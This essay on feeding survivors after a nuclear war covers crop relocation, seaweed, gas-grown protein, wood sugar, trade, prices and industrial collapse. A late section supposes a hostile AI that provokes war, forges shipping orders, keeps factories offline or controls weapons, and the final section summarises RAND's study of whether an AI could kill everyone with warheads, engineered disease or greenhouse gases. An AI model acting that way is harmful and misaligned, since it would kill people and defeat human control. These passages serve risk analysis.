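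Farmers would also have to slaughter most of the animals that eat grain, because feeding them uses up food. Slaughterhouses and cold stores might lack the capacity, so stopping breeding immediately would be easier. Meat would be plentiful for a few months and then scarce. Cattle, sheep and goats can live on grass and straw, and keeping them for milk yields about six times as many calories as raising them for meat. Grass-fed milk might supply 8.5% of the world's calories, but most dairy cows in many regions are Holsteins, which farmers usually feed grain as well as grass. It is unclear how much milk they would give on straw.

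The world's six months of food stocks would last longer if other sources supplied a share *p* of what people need:

*months of food = 6 ÷ (1 − p)*

If other sources supply a third of the food, stocks last nine months, and if they supply half, stocks last a year. The extra time matters because most new production would take six months to a year to arrive. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models the whole food system after a 150 Tg war. García Martínez and colleagues report the model's estimate that diversion, rationing, careful use of stocks and less waste could together raise the food supply from 15% to 51% of what people need.

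The date of the war also matters. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022) assumes that it happens in May, when northern grain stocks are near their lowest because the harvest hasn't started. The paper also considers a case in which people can't get at the grain stocks at all. Meat and fish would then have to replace much of the bread and rice, and people might eat a dangerous amount of protein.

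### Relocated crops

In a severe nuclear winter, most of the north would have no useful growing season. Much of the tropics would stay free of frost but become too cool for current crops, so farmers there could plant northern crops instead. Potatoes, rapeseed and some beans can grow between 0 and 15 °C, and wheat, barley and sugar beet also survive some frost.

*Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer model of six major crops to test the effect of relocation. Without relocation, calorie production in the worst year falls by 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg. In the 150 Tg case, switching large areas to cold-tolerant crops such as rapeseed could double production, but only to 30% of normal, so there would still be widespread famine without other food.

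The best crops to plant depend on how bad the winter is. The model's best mix includes more rice and maize in the milder cases, since these crops yield many calories but need warmth. Farmers would have to choose before anyone knew exactly how much soot was in the stratosphere, so they could lose the crop if the winter was worse than they had planned for, and would grow fewer calories than they could have if it was milder.

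Crop models are based on crops grown in normal sunlight, so they could be badly wrong about nuclear winter. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports the first growth-chamber test of staple crops under these conditions. Researchers from ALLFED and Pennsylvania State University grew wheat, canola (a type of rapeseed) and potatoes in chambers that imitated the low light and cold of an extreme nuclear winter at two sites.

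The tropical chamber was at 18–20 °C, with about a tenth of the light of full midday sun. Wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the global average. Canola and potatoes produced about as much as they do on average today. In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. Harvesting by hand still recovered 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare, but machines would recover much less from a flattened field. Wheat in a brighter chamber stayed upright, which suggests that low light caused the collapse. Canola stayed upright in both.

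These results are encouraging for the tropics but bad news for wheat in temperate countries, where models may overestimate harvests because they don't account for collapsing stems. However, the tropical wheat result comes from only six pots, three of them short of water, and the canola and potato results come from one pot each. The plants also grew in a chamber, without pests, storms or sudden frosts.

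Farmers need seed in the right place before the planting season, and the seed of some crops is much easier to move. At typical sowing rates, a tonne of seed plants about 200 hectares of rapeseed or 7 hectares of wheat, but less than half a hectare of potatoes. Potatoes also keep badly, so farmers might have to spend several seasons multiplying them. Farmers could plant wheat that people had stored to eat, but this would leave less food for the hungriest months.

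Farmers who have grown rice all their lives would also need to learn how to grow rapeseed. García Martínez and colleagues want trials to measure how quickly large numbers of farmers can switch to unfamiliar crops. Turchin and Denkenberger (2025), in *A Transfer of Agricultural Practices from North to Equatorial Regions*, suggest moving northern methods, including simple frost protection, along with the crops.

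Another option is to grow different varieties of the same crop. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, Shi, Montes and colleagues simulated growing maize in a nuclear winter, switching to varieties that ripen sooner as temperatures fell. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, the team proposes preparing kits of fast-growing, cold-adapted seed.

Farmers could also plant more land. By one estimate, they could double the world's cropland in less than a year, partly by clearing young forest on gentle slopes. The main shortage would probably be of machines to fell trees and level ground. Northern countries that could no longer farm might have some to spare, but they would have to be willing to send them to the tropics.

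### New Zealand's frost-resistant crops

New Zealand is one of the few temperate countries that might keep a growing season even with 150 Tg of soot. The surrounding ocean would limit the cooling to about 5 °C, but frost could still arrive at the wrong time. Ophir, an inland town in the south, has about 93 frost-free days a year and would lose about 24 of them with each degree of cooling, leaving about 21 after three degrees. Tauranga, on the northern coast, has about 350 frost-free days and would lose about 50 with the first degree.

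The table shows the temperatures at which frost damages different crops.

| Crop | Damaging temperature |
|---|---|
| Potato leaves, maize | 0 to −2 °C |
| Cereals in ear | −2 to −4 °C |
| Carrots, sugar beet, spring canola | −4 to −7 °C |
| Winter barley, winter canola | −7 to −10 °C |
| Winter wheat | −10 to −15 °C |
| Winter rye | below −15 °C |

Winter wheat is hardy while it is young, but a mild frost can ruin it once the ears have formed. A cold snap in early summer could therefore destroy a crop that had survived the winter.

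Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, used linear programming to find the mix of frost-resistant crops that could feed New Zealand's 5.1 million people from the least land. Each person had to get at least 8,686 kilojoules (about 2,080 kilocalories) and 81 grams of protein a day.

The best mix was wheat and carrots. A hectare of carrots produces about 187 gigajoules of food energy, compared with 139 for wheat, but wheat produces nearly twice as much protein. Wheat alone almost meets both the energy and protein targets, and a few carrots supply the missing energy. At these yields, each person needs about 0.023 hectares, so the country needs about 116,000 hectares. With the 61% fall in yields that Wilson and colleagues assume for 150 Tg, it would need nearly 300,000 hectares.

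New Zealand's current production of frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of feeding its population even with normal yields, and 71% short with 150 Tg of soot. Yet the country's food exports contain almost four times the energy that its people eat. Most of those exports are dairy products, which depend on imported diesel and fertiliser, daily collection by lorry and large factories. The solution is therefore to grow more wheat before a war or switch to it quickly afterwards.

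A study of the New Zealand city of Palmerston North reached almost the same mix of crops, 97% wheat and 3% carrots. Live Science's *Scientists find the best crops to grow during the apocalypse* reports that the city would need about 1,140 hectares of food crops just outside its boundary, in addition to the food it could grow inside. Another 110 hectares of canola would fuel the tractors.

### Simple greenhouses

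Greenhouses let farmers grow rice, maize and soybeans in places that have become too cool for these crops. Emergency designs are cheap, with a wooden or plastic frame, plastic sheeting, no heating, and vents that open by hand. García Martínez and colleagues cite a model in which these greenhouses supply about 30% of the world's food after the first year.

Growers already use greenhouses on more than 1.3 million hectares, so there is little doubt that they work in normal sunlight. But that is less than a thousandth of the world's cultivated land. Building many more would require factories and sawmills to produce far more plastic sheeting and timber than they do now, and nobody has tested how fast they could do so.

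Greenhouse plastic also blocks some light, which would be a worse problem in nuclear winter than it is today. The collapsed wheat suggests that some crops could have enough warmth but too little light to grow properly, and this might happen in greenhouses in the dim north. In the tropics, where more light would remain, the extra warmth should be worth the lost light.

### Food that needs no farmland

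Other candidates need neither soil nor a mild climate. The table uses estimates that García Martínez and colleagues collected, and timings for gas protein and wood sugar from Pham and colleagues. The cost of seaweed is calculated from a range of $0.50 to $1 per kilogram of dry weight.

| Food | Possible output | Timing | Cost of a day's calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | equal to 45% of the calories people need | less than a year | $0.43–0.86 |
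| Protein from natural gas | all the protein people need | first large supplies after about a year, full output after a few years | $1.65–2.81 |
| Sugar from wood | in principle, all the calories people need | first large supplies after about six months | $0.43–0.91 |

These figures assume that factories, power supplies and trade keep working. They come from models of industries that exist on a much smaller scale, and ALLFED researchers did most of the modelling.

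### Seaweed

Farmers grow seaweed on ropes that hang from buoys. They tie small pieces to the ropes, harvest most of the new growth and use the rest to seed more rope. The work takes a lot of labor but little experience.

In 2024 Florian Jehn and colleagues modelled where seaweed could grow after a 150 Tg war. They used *Gracilaria tikvahiae*, a red seaweed that can grow by about 30% a day in ideal conditions. The model lowers this rate wherever the water is too dark, too cold, too fresh or salty, or too poor in nutrients:

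*daily growth = 30% × light × temperature × salinity × nutrients*

Each factor ranges from 0 to 1. For example, if the factors were 0.6 for light, 0.9 for temperature, 1 for salinity and 0.5 for nutrients, the seaweed would grow by about 8% a day.

In the model, seaweed grows better in more severe nuclear winters, because it gains more from extra nutrients than it loses from the darkness. In warm seas, a layer of warm, less dense water sits on top of colder water that is rich in nitrate and phosphate. When soot cools the surface, the top layer becomes denser and sinks more easily, so deeper water mixes upwards and brings nutrients with it. In fishery models, however, the catch of wild fish falls by up to about 29% with 150 Tg of soot, because the plankton at the bottom of the food chain need light.

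Seaweed's growth rate would not limit production. Supplying 45% of the world's calories would take roughly 1,100 million dry tonnes of seaweed a year, more than 350 times the roughly 3 million that farmers harvested in 2012. Even at 5% growth a day, seaweed doubles in two weeks, so the eight or nine doublings needed would take about four months if there were enough space to farm it.

The farms would be short of ropes, buoys, anchors and boats. At the yields in the model, they would cover between about 340,000 and 1.2 million square kilometres, roughly the areas of Germany and South Africa. If growers hung lines 5 metres apart (an invented spacing), each square kilometre would take 200 kilometres of rope. Even the smaller area would need nearly 70 million kilometres, enough to circle the Earth about 1,700 times.

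The largest area of fast seaweed growth is in the eastern Pacific, where cold, nutrient-rich water already rises, but farming there would cost more because the water is deep and far from land. Seaweed would be cheapest to grow in shallow water near tropical ports. Indonesia, Nigeria and India are among the countries with the most potential. Drying accounts for about half of the cost.

Seaweed contains so much iodine that people could not safely get close to half their calories from it. Too much iodine can damage the thyroid gland, and American authorities put the safe upper limit for adults at 1,100 micrograms a day. If a dried seaweed contained 50 micrograms per gram, an adult would reach that limit at 22 grams, which supplies less than 3% of a day's calories. If boiling removed nine-tenths of the iodine, an adult could eat 220 grams, or about a quarter of a day's calories, before reaching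 the limit.

Iodine content varies widely between species, so the choice of seaweed matters as much as the cooking. Many people outside East Asia also lack the gut bacteria that break down seaweed well. Much of the 45% would therefore have to be used as animal feed or fuel, where it could replace crops that people can eat, although feeding it to animals would waste most of its calories.

### Single-cell protein

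Factories can make a protein-rich powder without sunlight by growing bacteria that live on methane, the main component of natural gas. The factory bubbles methane and oxygen through a tank of warm water that contains ammonia and minerals. As the bacteria multiply, the factory continuously draws some of them off, then heats and dries them into the powder. The process needs very little land.

Bacteria grown on natural gas could meet everyone's protein needs using between 7% and 11% of the world's natural gas. A day's protein would cost about $0.15 to $0.25, which is cheap for a supplement, but the bacteria would be an expensive source of calories.

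Factories are much scarcer. Companies already sell some of this protein, but they are still mostly trying it out as animal feed. Giving eight billion people 60 grams of protein a day would take 175 million tonnes a year. The industry that makes lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to feed, took decades to reach about 2.2 million tonnes a year.

Building around the clock could speed up construction about fourfold, because a 40-hour week uses less than a quarter of the available hours and crews could work in shifts. But some delays don't depend on labour. If a factory normally takes two years, with half spent on construction and half on waiting for reactors and testing them, continuous work would cut the total to about 15 months. To go faster, governments would need spare equipment or finished designs before the war. García Martínez and colleagues want someone to build a small plant at emergency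 speed to find out how long it takes.

Other bacteria live on hydrogen, which factories can make by splitting water with electricity. This method also works in countries without natural gas, but only a little over 10% of the electricity ends up as food calories. At 10%, producing one person's 2,100 kilocalories a day would take about 24 kilowatt-hours, and feeding eight billion people this way alone would take more than twice the electricity the world now generates. Hydrogen-fed bacteria are therefore best suited to supplying part of people's protein in places with reliable hydroelectric or nuclear power. Growing microscopic algae under lamps is even less efficient, at about 2%.

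### Sugar from wood

Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, a long chain of sugar molecules that people can't digest. A factory can loosen the fibres with heat, pressure or chemicals, and then add enzymes that cut the cellulose into sugar.

Paper mills already have the equipment to handle wood and loosen its fibres, so converting them to make sugar should be faster than building new factories. Existing factories that make fuel from straw and wood could switch to food even more easily. Pham and colleagues estimate that significant amounts of sugar could be available about six months after the war.

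If factories converted all the world's harvested wood and crop residues into sugar, it would contain roughly as many calories as everyone needs. But people would also want the wood for heating and the straw for cattle. The factories would also need a large supply of enzymes, which other factories would have to make. Sugar contains no protein, fat or vitamins, so people could only live on it if they also ate other foods. Microbes can feed on the sugar too, so it could be the raw material for making vitamins and essential fats.

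Mushrooms can grow on wood without any light, but they are mostly water. The 44 million tonnes grown in 2021 contained only about 0.2% of the calories the world needs. Mushrooms would be more useful for their vitamin D.

### One day's food

Pham and colleagues combined these foods into diets of 2,100 kilocalories a day. The diet below is for the third stage of the famine, when relocated crops and new factories are producing food but the greenhouses have failed.

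| Food | Grams a day | Kilocalories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | 575 | 500 | 24% |
| Wheat | 106 | 350 | 17% |
| Barley | 41 | 50 | 2% |
| Canola oil | 28 | 250 | 12% |
| Beef fat | 29 | 200 | 10% |
| Milk | 164 | 100 | 5% |
| Seaweed, dried | 72 | 175 | 8% |
| Bacteria grown on methane | 57 | 300 | 14% |
| Spirulina (edible microbes grown in ponds), dried | 17 | 50 | 2% |
| Wood sugar | 31 | 125 | 6% |

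More than half of this diet comes from potatoes, wheat, barley and canola, so it is plain but familiar. Relying on these crops is also a weakness, because in the 150 Tg model the worst year's harvest is only about 30% of normal even after relocation. If people ate all of that harvest, instead of the usual 55%, it would supply roughly half of what they get from today's food system. The diet is therefore barely possible in the worst year, and only if farmers have already finished relocating crops and no grain goes to animals.

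This diet would leave people most seriously short of vitamin D, vitamin K and linoleic acid, an essential fat. They would also get too little vitamin E and calcium, and perhaps too little vitamin A and B12. They would get too much iodine from the seaweed unless they boiled it.

Industry already makes enough vitamin A, B12 and C, and enough calcium, to cover the world's basic needs, so the main task would be distribution. Vitamin D would be harder to supply because the usual supplement comes from the grease in sheep's wool, and there would be fewer sheep. Sunbathing would not replace it, because soot would block some of the ultraviolet light that makes vitamin D in the skin, while damage to the ozone layer could let in dangerous amounts. Treating mushrooms or yeast with ultraviolet lamps would provide vitamin D without sheep or sunlight. Vegetable oils supply linoleic acid, and fermenting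 soybeans raises their content of one form of vitamin K about a hundredfold. Both nutrients would be easier to supply with working greenhouses to grow the soybeans.

Pham and colleagues conclude that nobody would have to develop a life-threatening deficiency, but this holds only for people who receive the whole diet. The diet is meant for an average adult weighing 62 kilograms, and its 2,100 kilocalories a day would be too little for most men. Pregnant women and small children would need a different diet.

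### Untested at emergency speed

The obvious objection is that these measures are untested at emergency speed. No country has switched millions of farmers to unfamiliar crops in one season, and nobody has covered a region with greenhouses in a few months, converted a paper mill to food production in an emergency, or built a protein factory around the clock. Even optimistic peacetime plans are slow by comparison. In a 2016 World Bank scenario, seaweed output grows by 14% a year to reach 500 million dry tonnes by 2050. The emergency plan requires more than twice that amount within about a year.

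Governments diverted crops from animals to people during the Second World War, and doing so again is the least speculative part of the plan. The war also showed that production can grow much faster than it does in peacetime. The first American Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about eight months to build in 1941, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks. Shipyards sped up by repeating a simple design, making large sections separately and training people who had never built ships.

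Producing food without sunlight has precedents. Germany made edible fat from coal during the Second World War. In the 1980s the British company ICI ran a large factory that grew bacteria on methanol, a liquid made from natural gas, and sold the protein as animal feed. The factory closed because soybeans were cheaper, but it would not face that competition if soybeans could not be grown.

These examples show that the products can be made and that industry can expand quickly under pressure. They are weaker evidence that it could expand before food stocks ran out. American shipyards had two years to improve, and they started with a working design on a continent that no enemy was bombing. Food stocks would give the makers of protein and rope between six months and a year. The amounts of fat and bacteria produced were also small compared with what a single large country eats.

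Small trials before a disaster could remove some of the doubt. The growth-chamber experiment used only a few pots, but it showed that wheat might fall over in low light, a problem that the crop models behind earlier famine estimates left out. Seaweed farms and protein factories probably also have unforeseen problems that will appear only when someone tries to build them quickly.

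## Whether the food would reach survivors

After a nuclear war, the world may produce much less food than it technically could, and hungry people may be able to obtain much less than it produces. A paper mill might have the equipment to make sugar for a million people, but its owners won't convert it if the power is off or nobody can pay. Even if they do, their government may ban exports while people starve in the next country.

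Most estimates of resilient food measure only what the world could produce. In the chain, *f* depends on what the world would actually produce, and *d* depends on what people could obtain.

### A model of the whole food system

Rivers and colleagues' model, published in the journal Global Food Security, assumes a 150 Tg war starting in May and the world's 2020 population. For each month of the next ten years, it adds up the food from stocks, fields, fisheries, animals and new sources. It then calculates the schedule of storing and eating that leaves as much food as possible for the worst month. The result is the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day through that month if everyone else got nothing.

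The model treats each country separately when there is no trade, but treats the world as one country when there is, so it leaves out the cost and delay of shipping.

| Measures taken | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste; crops diverted from biofuel after 6 months and from animal feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| The same, plus rationing and feeding people before animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
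| The same, plus resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Without trade or any of these measures, the available food in the model would meet only 15% of needs, compared with 116% under actual conditions in 2020.

Resilient foods alone could raise the share of people fed from 51% to 68%, and trade alone could raise it to 69%. Either would feed well over a billion more people. Together they could feed everyone, which is more than their separate gains add up to, because without trade a country with more seaweed than its people can eat can't send it to a country with none. But the surplus would be only 9%, so losing about 8% of the food to storms, theft or fighting would eliminate it.

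People and companies currently waste 24–29% of food after the harvest, and the model assumes that tripled prices would immediately cut this to 6–10%. If waste fell from 27% to 8%, the same harvest would feed about 26% more people. But poor households may be unable to afford food at prices high enough to stop rich households from throwing it away.

Rationing in the model means saving stocks and preserved meat for the coldest years. Without it, resilient foods add 11 points instead of 17. Rationing would be very hard, because a government would have to withhold food from hungry people on the grounds that others might be hungrier two years later. The model also starts with stocks equal to about twelve months of minimum needs before waste, twice the six months that García Martínez and colleagues assume. Reducing waste, diverting crops and rationing would meet 28% of needs without trade, instead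 of 37%, if countries left their usual reserves untouched.

Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best case. It depends on two-thirds of the world's paper mills switching to making sugar, and on 190 million hectares of new greenhouses, more than a hundred times the area growers have today. Its assumption about seaweed is more cautious, at no more than 10% of people's calories. But the analysis leaves out bombed infrastructure, frozen water pipes, failed banks, lost trade in fertiliser and further fighting, so its percentages are better read as upper limits on the share of people who would survive the famine.

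### Trade when the exporters have no food

Governments have banned food exports in crises far milder than a nuclear war, including the rice shortage of 2007–08, the start of the pandemic in 2020 and the war in Ukraine in 2022. Each ban raises prices elsewhere and gives other governments a reason to impose their own. Rivers and colleagues expect most food trade to stop after a nuclear war unless governments have agreed beforehand to maintain it.

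Resilient food could make bans less likely, because a government that expects plenty of seaweed or sugar next year has less reason to hoard wheat now. Countries might also send food early in return for supplies later, but this would raise the commitment problem again, since the country that received food first might not repay it.

Open ports would help little if exporters had no food to sell. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice in the third year after a nuclear war that put 37 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. In their model, most countries lost between half and all of their imports, mainly because cold had ruined the harvests of the biggest exporters. Removing the warring countries from the trade network made little further difference. With 150 Tg of soot, most countries lost almost all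 their imports.

The model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest, which probably overestimates exports. Suppose a country harvests 100 units of wheat, eats 60 and exports 40. If the harvest falls to 70, the model cuts exports to 28, but if people still ate 60, only 10 would be left to export. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it doesn't let countries find new suppliers.

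The 109% result would depend on new suppliers. With 150 Tg of soot in the atmosphere, keeping today's trade routes open would achieve little, because many of today's exporters would have lost their harvests. Ships would have to carry unfamiliar foods along new routes, for example seaweed from Indonesia to northern cities.

The prospects are much better after a small war. Hochman, Zhang and colleagues estimate in *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war* (2022) that with 5 Tg of soot and a robust trading system, the world's food supply would fall by only a few per cent. After a war of that size, keeping trade going probably matters more than producing new food.

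### Prices

High prices encourage farmers to plant more and consumers to waste less. Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock*, find that these incentives could make the fall in consumption smaller than earlier studies suggested. But cereal prices still rise steeply in all their scenarios and could exceed ten times today's level in several.

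People could starve even if the world had enough food. If cereal prices rose tenfold, a household that now spends 30% of its income on cereals would need three times its income to buy the same amount. A household that spends 2% would need only 20% of its income and could still buy meat, so farmers would keep feeding grain to animals.

In the model without trade, feeding people first raises the share of food needs met from 37% to 51%, enough for about a billion more people. Rivers and colleagues doubt that markets alone would achieve this, because diverting crops from feed and biofuel to people may not be profitable in the first 6 to 12 months. They think governments may need to pass laws in advance. During the Second World War, Britain combined rationing with price controls, and the diet of its poorest people improved. However, Britain had a working government and still imported food.

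The very poor would struggle to afford resilient food even if it were cheap to produce. At estimated production costs, someone living on $2 a day would spend between a fifth and a half of their income to get all their calories from seaweed or wood sugar. Gas-fed bacteria would cost them more than four-fifths of their income, and possibly more than all of it. Transport and profit would raise the price further.

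Hinge and colleagues find that overestimating the shock does harm, but underestimating it does more. If traders expect one bad harvest when there will be five, they sell their food stocks too soon. The amount of soot would be very uncertain at first, so measuring it quickly and publishing the result could save many lives, even if no more food were produced.

### Lost factories and power

*Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates how much industry would survive. It calculates the direct damage by placing warheads on a map of industrial sites. It then estimates the resulting supply-chain losses using a curve fitted to seven historical disruptions.

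If India and Pakistan each fire 85 warheads of 15 kilotons at the other's cities, industrial output falls by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan. In the larger scenario, Russia hits the United States with 2,030 much more powerful warheads, and US output falls by about 58%. The study assumes proportionally similar damage in Russia. Lost trade then brings the worldwide fall to at least 20%.

Seven cases are weak evidence for the effects of a war far larger than any of them. The estimate also leaves out financial panic, high-altitude nuclear explosions and attacks on other NATO countries, all of which would raise it. Producing resilient food would require some industries to grow enormously in the same year that industry as a whole shrank by a fifth or more. Rope makers, for instance, would have to produce about 300 times as much synthetic rope as they did in 2016.

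Production could fail even without physical damage. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) warn in *Global Nuclear Effects* that even one nuclear weapon could disrupt markets, supply chains and digital networks worldwide. A factory with power and raw materials might then be unable to pay its suppliers. Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) that a limited exchange could cause food prices to soar and water and power to fail far from any explosion. Governments could be overwhelmed when people most needed their help.

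Such cascades are plausible, but how far they would spread is hard to predict. The National Academies point out that connected economies can also absorb shocks and move supplies quickly to where people need them. A country with no foreign trade is safe from a foreign banking crisis, but it cannot import food when its own harvest fails.

### Foods that survive a loss of industry

The candidate foods depend on industry to very different degrees.

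| Food | What it needs from industry | If power and fuel run out |
|---|---|---|
| Protein from natural gas | gas, oxygen, ammonia, pumps, dryers, spare parts | production stops |
| Sugar from wood | heat, chemicals, enzymes from other factories | production stops |
| Greenhouse crops | plastic sheeting, timber, fertiliser | existing greenhouses still work until the plastic tears |
| Seaweed | rope, buoys, boats, heat for drying | existing farms can continue by hand and feed people near the coast |
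| Relocated crops | seed, fertiliser, diesel | farmers harvest less, and by hand |

Crops do best on this test because a field without fertiliser still produces a harvest, though a smaller one, while a protein factory produces nothing once it loses electricity. Farms that already use little fertiliser and machinery would lose least. In the trade model by Jehn and colleagues, most countries lose 20–30% of their wheat imports if the world runs out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides but keeps its sunlight.

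Losing sunlight and industry together would be much worse, with many countries losing 70–100% of their food imports. The combined loss would still be smaller than the sum of the two separate losses, because losing industry can't further reduce the harvest from a field that is already too cold to grow wheat.

Seaweed falls between crops and factory food in its dependence on industry, which is heavy in the first year but much lighter once the farms exist. Drying would remain a problem, since the air would be cold and humid and fuel would be scarce. Fresh seaweed is heavy and spoils, so a farm without dryers could feed a fishing town but not a city far inland.

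In the model by Rivers and colleagues, factory-made food helps most outside the tropics, where the ground freezes, while relocated crops, seaweed and greenhouses feed most people in the tropics. The United States and Russia would therefore need factory-made food most, but they would have just lost more than half their industrial output. The model allocates protein factories according to each country's pre-war industrial capital, so it includes production that these two countries would probably no longer have.

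### Obstacles specific to a war involving AI

A war that begins with a false alarm creates the same difficulties for food delivery as any other nuclear war of its size. Some other ways AI could be involved would create additional difficulties.

Attackers might use AI to shut down power grids, ports or payment systems before the first warhead lands. Jehn and colleagues list globally coordinated cyberattacks among the possible causes of worldwide infrastructure loss. Preparing for food shortages would still help, but seed stored near the fields, hand tools and printed instructions would be more useful than plans for protein factories. A computerised ration system could fail along with the network. If the attack left the machinery intact, factories could restart once engineers restored power, so plans and spare parts would still be of some use.

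Governments that think AI will determine who wins might also keep attacking each other's data centres, chip factories and power stations after the first exchange. Ships would avoid the areas under attack, and food factories on the same grids would lose power. Undamaged data centres would compete with food production for electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity in a day as it takes to make a day's food for a million people from hydrogen-fed bacteria. Preparation would then help most in countries outside the fighting. For the countries at war, a ceasefire would probably do more for the food supply than any new technology.

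If people shut down a hostile AI after it provoked the war, food would help as much as after any other nuclear war. Getting food to survivors would be hardest if the AI remained active, and the value of food would then depend on what the AI could control. If it could act through computer networks but not weapons or machines, it might forge shipping orders or keep factories offline, so local crops and fishing would be the safest sources of food. If it controlled weapons and was trying to kill everyone, food would help only the people it couldn't reach, and hunger would no longer be their main danger.

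A value of *d* estimated for an ordinary nuclear war would therefore be too high for these wars. How much too high is a guess, but *d* could be close to zero in the last case.

### Countries that could keep producing

Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left after a 37 Tg war, according to Jehn and colleagues, and if it stopped selling, the world's wheat trade would effectively end. One government's decision on exports could therefore affect hundreds of millions of people. Argentina could also have food to spare. India would grow more wheat than any other country but would probably eat most of it. Its rice exports would fall less, and most countries would lose 30–50% of their rice imports.

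New Zealand could feed itself on wheat and carrots if its farmers planted enough of them. But its only oil refinery closed in 2022, so all its petrol and diesel arrives by ship.

With 150 Tg of soot, survivors in the United States and Russia would have to rely on food stocks, the remaining factories and imports from countries that had little reason to help them.

Countries far from the war could be in nearly as much danger. After the 37 Tg war, Türkiye loses about 8 million tonnes of wheat imports, enough calories for roughly 35 million people for a year. Egypt, Indonesia and China also lose large amounts. In the 150 Tg model without trade, resilient foods arrive too late to prevent much of the starvation in Nigeria, because its harvest comes late in the year and its stocks are small.

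Few governments have prepared for anything on this scale. Finland keeps at least six months' worth of grain in reserve, and Switzerland requires companies to store several months' supply of staple foods. Both systems are meant for wars and blockades in which farming continues. A 2022 US law requires the federal government to assess global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, and to plan for civilians' basic needs. In 2023 ALLFED and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking think tank, proposed a plan for feeding Argentina through a nuclear winter, but it doesn't bind the government.

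Plans for reserves and production also leave out trade, which adds as much food in the model as all the resilient foods combined. Governments could agree before a war which exporters will keep selling and what they will get in return. These terms would be much harder to negotiate once people were hungry.

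## Whether famine after nuclear war could end humanity

In the worst famine that Xia's team modelled, about 5.3 billion people would lack food, but more than a billion would still have enough to eat. A famine could therefore be the worst event in history without ending humanity. For anyone who cares mainly about existential catastrophe, the case for resilient food depends on what would happen to the survivors.

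### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What happens | What food could change |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Millions or billions die, but states and industry survive in much of the world. | It saves lives directly. |
| Collapse with recovery | States and industry fail almost everywhere, and survivors rebuild over decades or centuries. | It could prevent the collapse or speed up the recovery. |
| Collapse without recovery | People survive but never rebuild. | It could leave more people and skills to rebuild with. |
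| Extinction | Everyone dies. | It helps only if hunger would have killed the last survivors. |

Only the last two are existential catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity can recover without restoring today's institutions or technology, as long as people keep or regain the capacity for a viable future. More food would not prevent another kind of existential catastrophe they describe, permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all influence over where civilisation goes.

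Famine is unlikely to kill everyone, because each death leaves more food for the survivors. Suppose the world could produce only 1,000 kilocalories per person a day. If people shared this equally, everyone would eventually starve, because a resting body uses roughly 1,140. But about half could eat enough to live if the food were shared unequally. Hoarding and export bans therefore make extinction less likely, even though they make a famine deadlier.

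Harvests wouldn't fail everywhere, either. In Xia's simulations, Australia's output of staple crops and sea fish is 24% above normal in the second year after a 150 Tg war. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an online essay, objects that refugees could overwhelm refuges such as New Zealand. That could kill many people there, but humanity would go extinct only if nobody survived in any refuge.

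Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from disasters, considered a nuclear winter that kills 90% of people and a war with nuclear and biological weapons that kills 99.99%, leaving about 800,000 survivors. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, she says she found extinction through nuclear winter implausible, but then realised she did not know whether a collapse would lead to extinction later. She came to think later extinction was unlikely, partly because scattered groups of survivors would face different dangers.

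Suppose, for illustration, that the 800,000 live in 1,000 separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The chance would be much higher if a danger such as an engineered disease could reach survivors everywhere.

Permanent collapse is harder to rule out than extinction because nobody has seen an industrial civilisation fall and rebuild.

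### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

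For nuclear weapons, they supposed that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. They judged that some people would probably survive, for three reasons:

- People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all.
- Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland.

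The comparison with the dinosaurs' extinction doesn't establish how much soot people could survive. But small mammals survived that asteroid impact without tools or stored food, so it is reasonable to expect some people to survive a smaller catastrophe.

The team was less reassuring about other weapons. It thought a combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report also considers combined attacks, in which a disease would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the remaining population centres.

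RAND's hypothesis is easy to defend because only a conclusive threat would refute it. The three-person team found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction, which is decent evidence that there is no easy way. It is little evidence about the risk of collapse, which the team deliberately left out.

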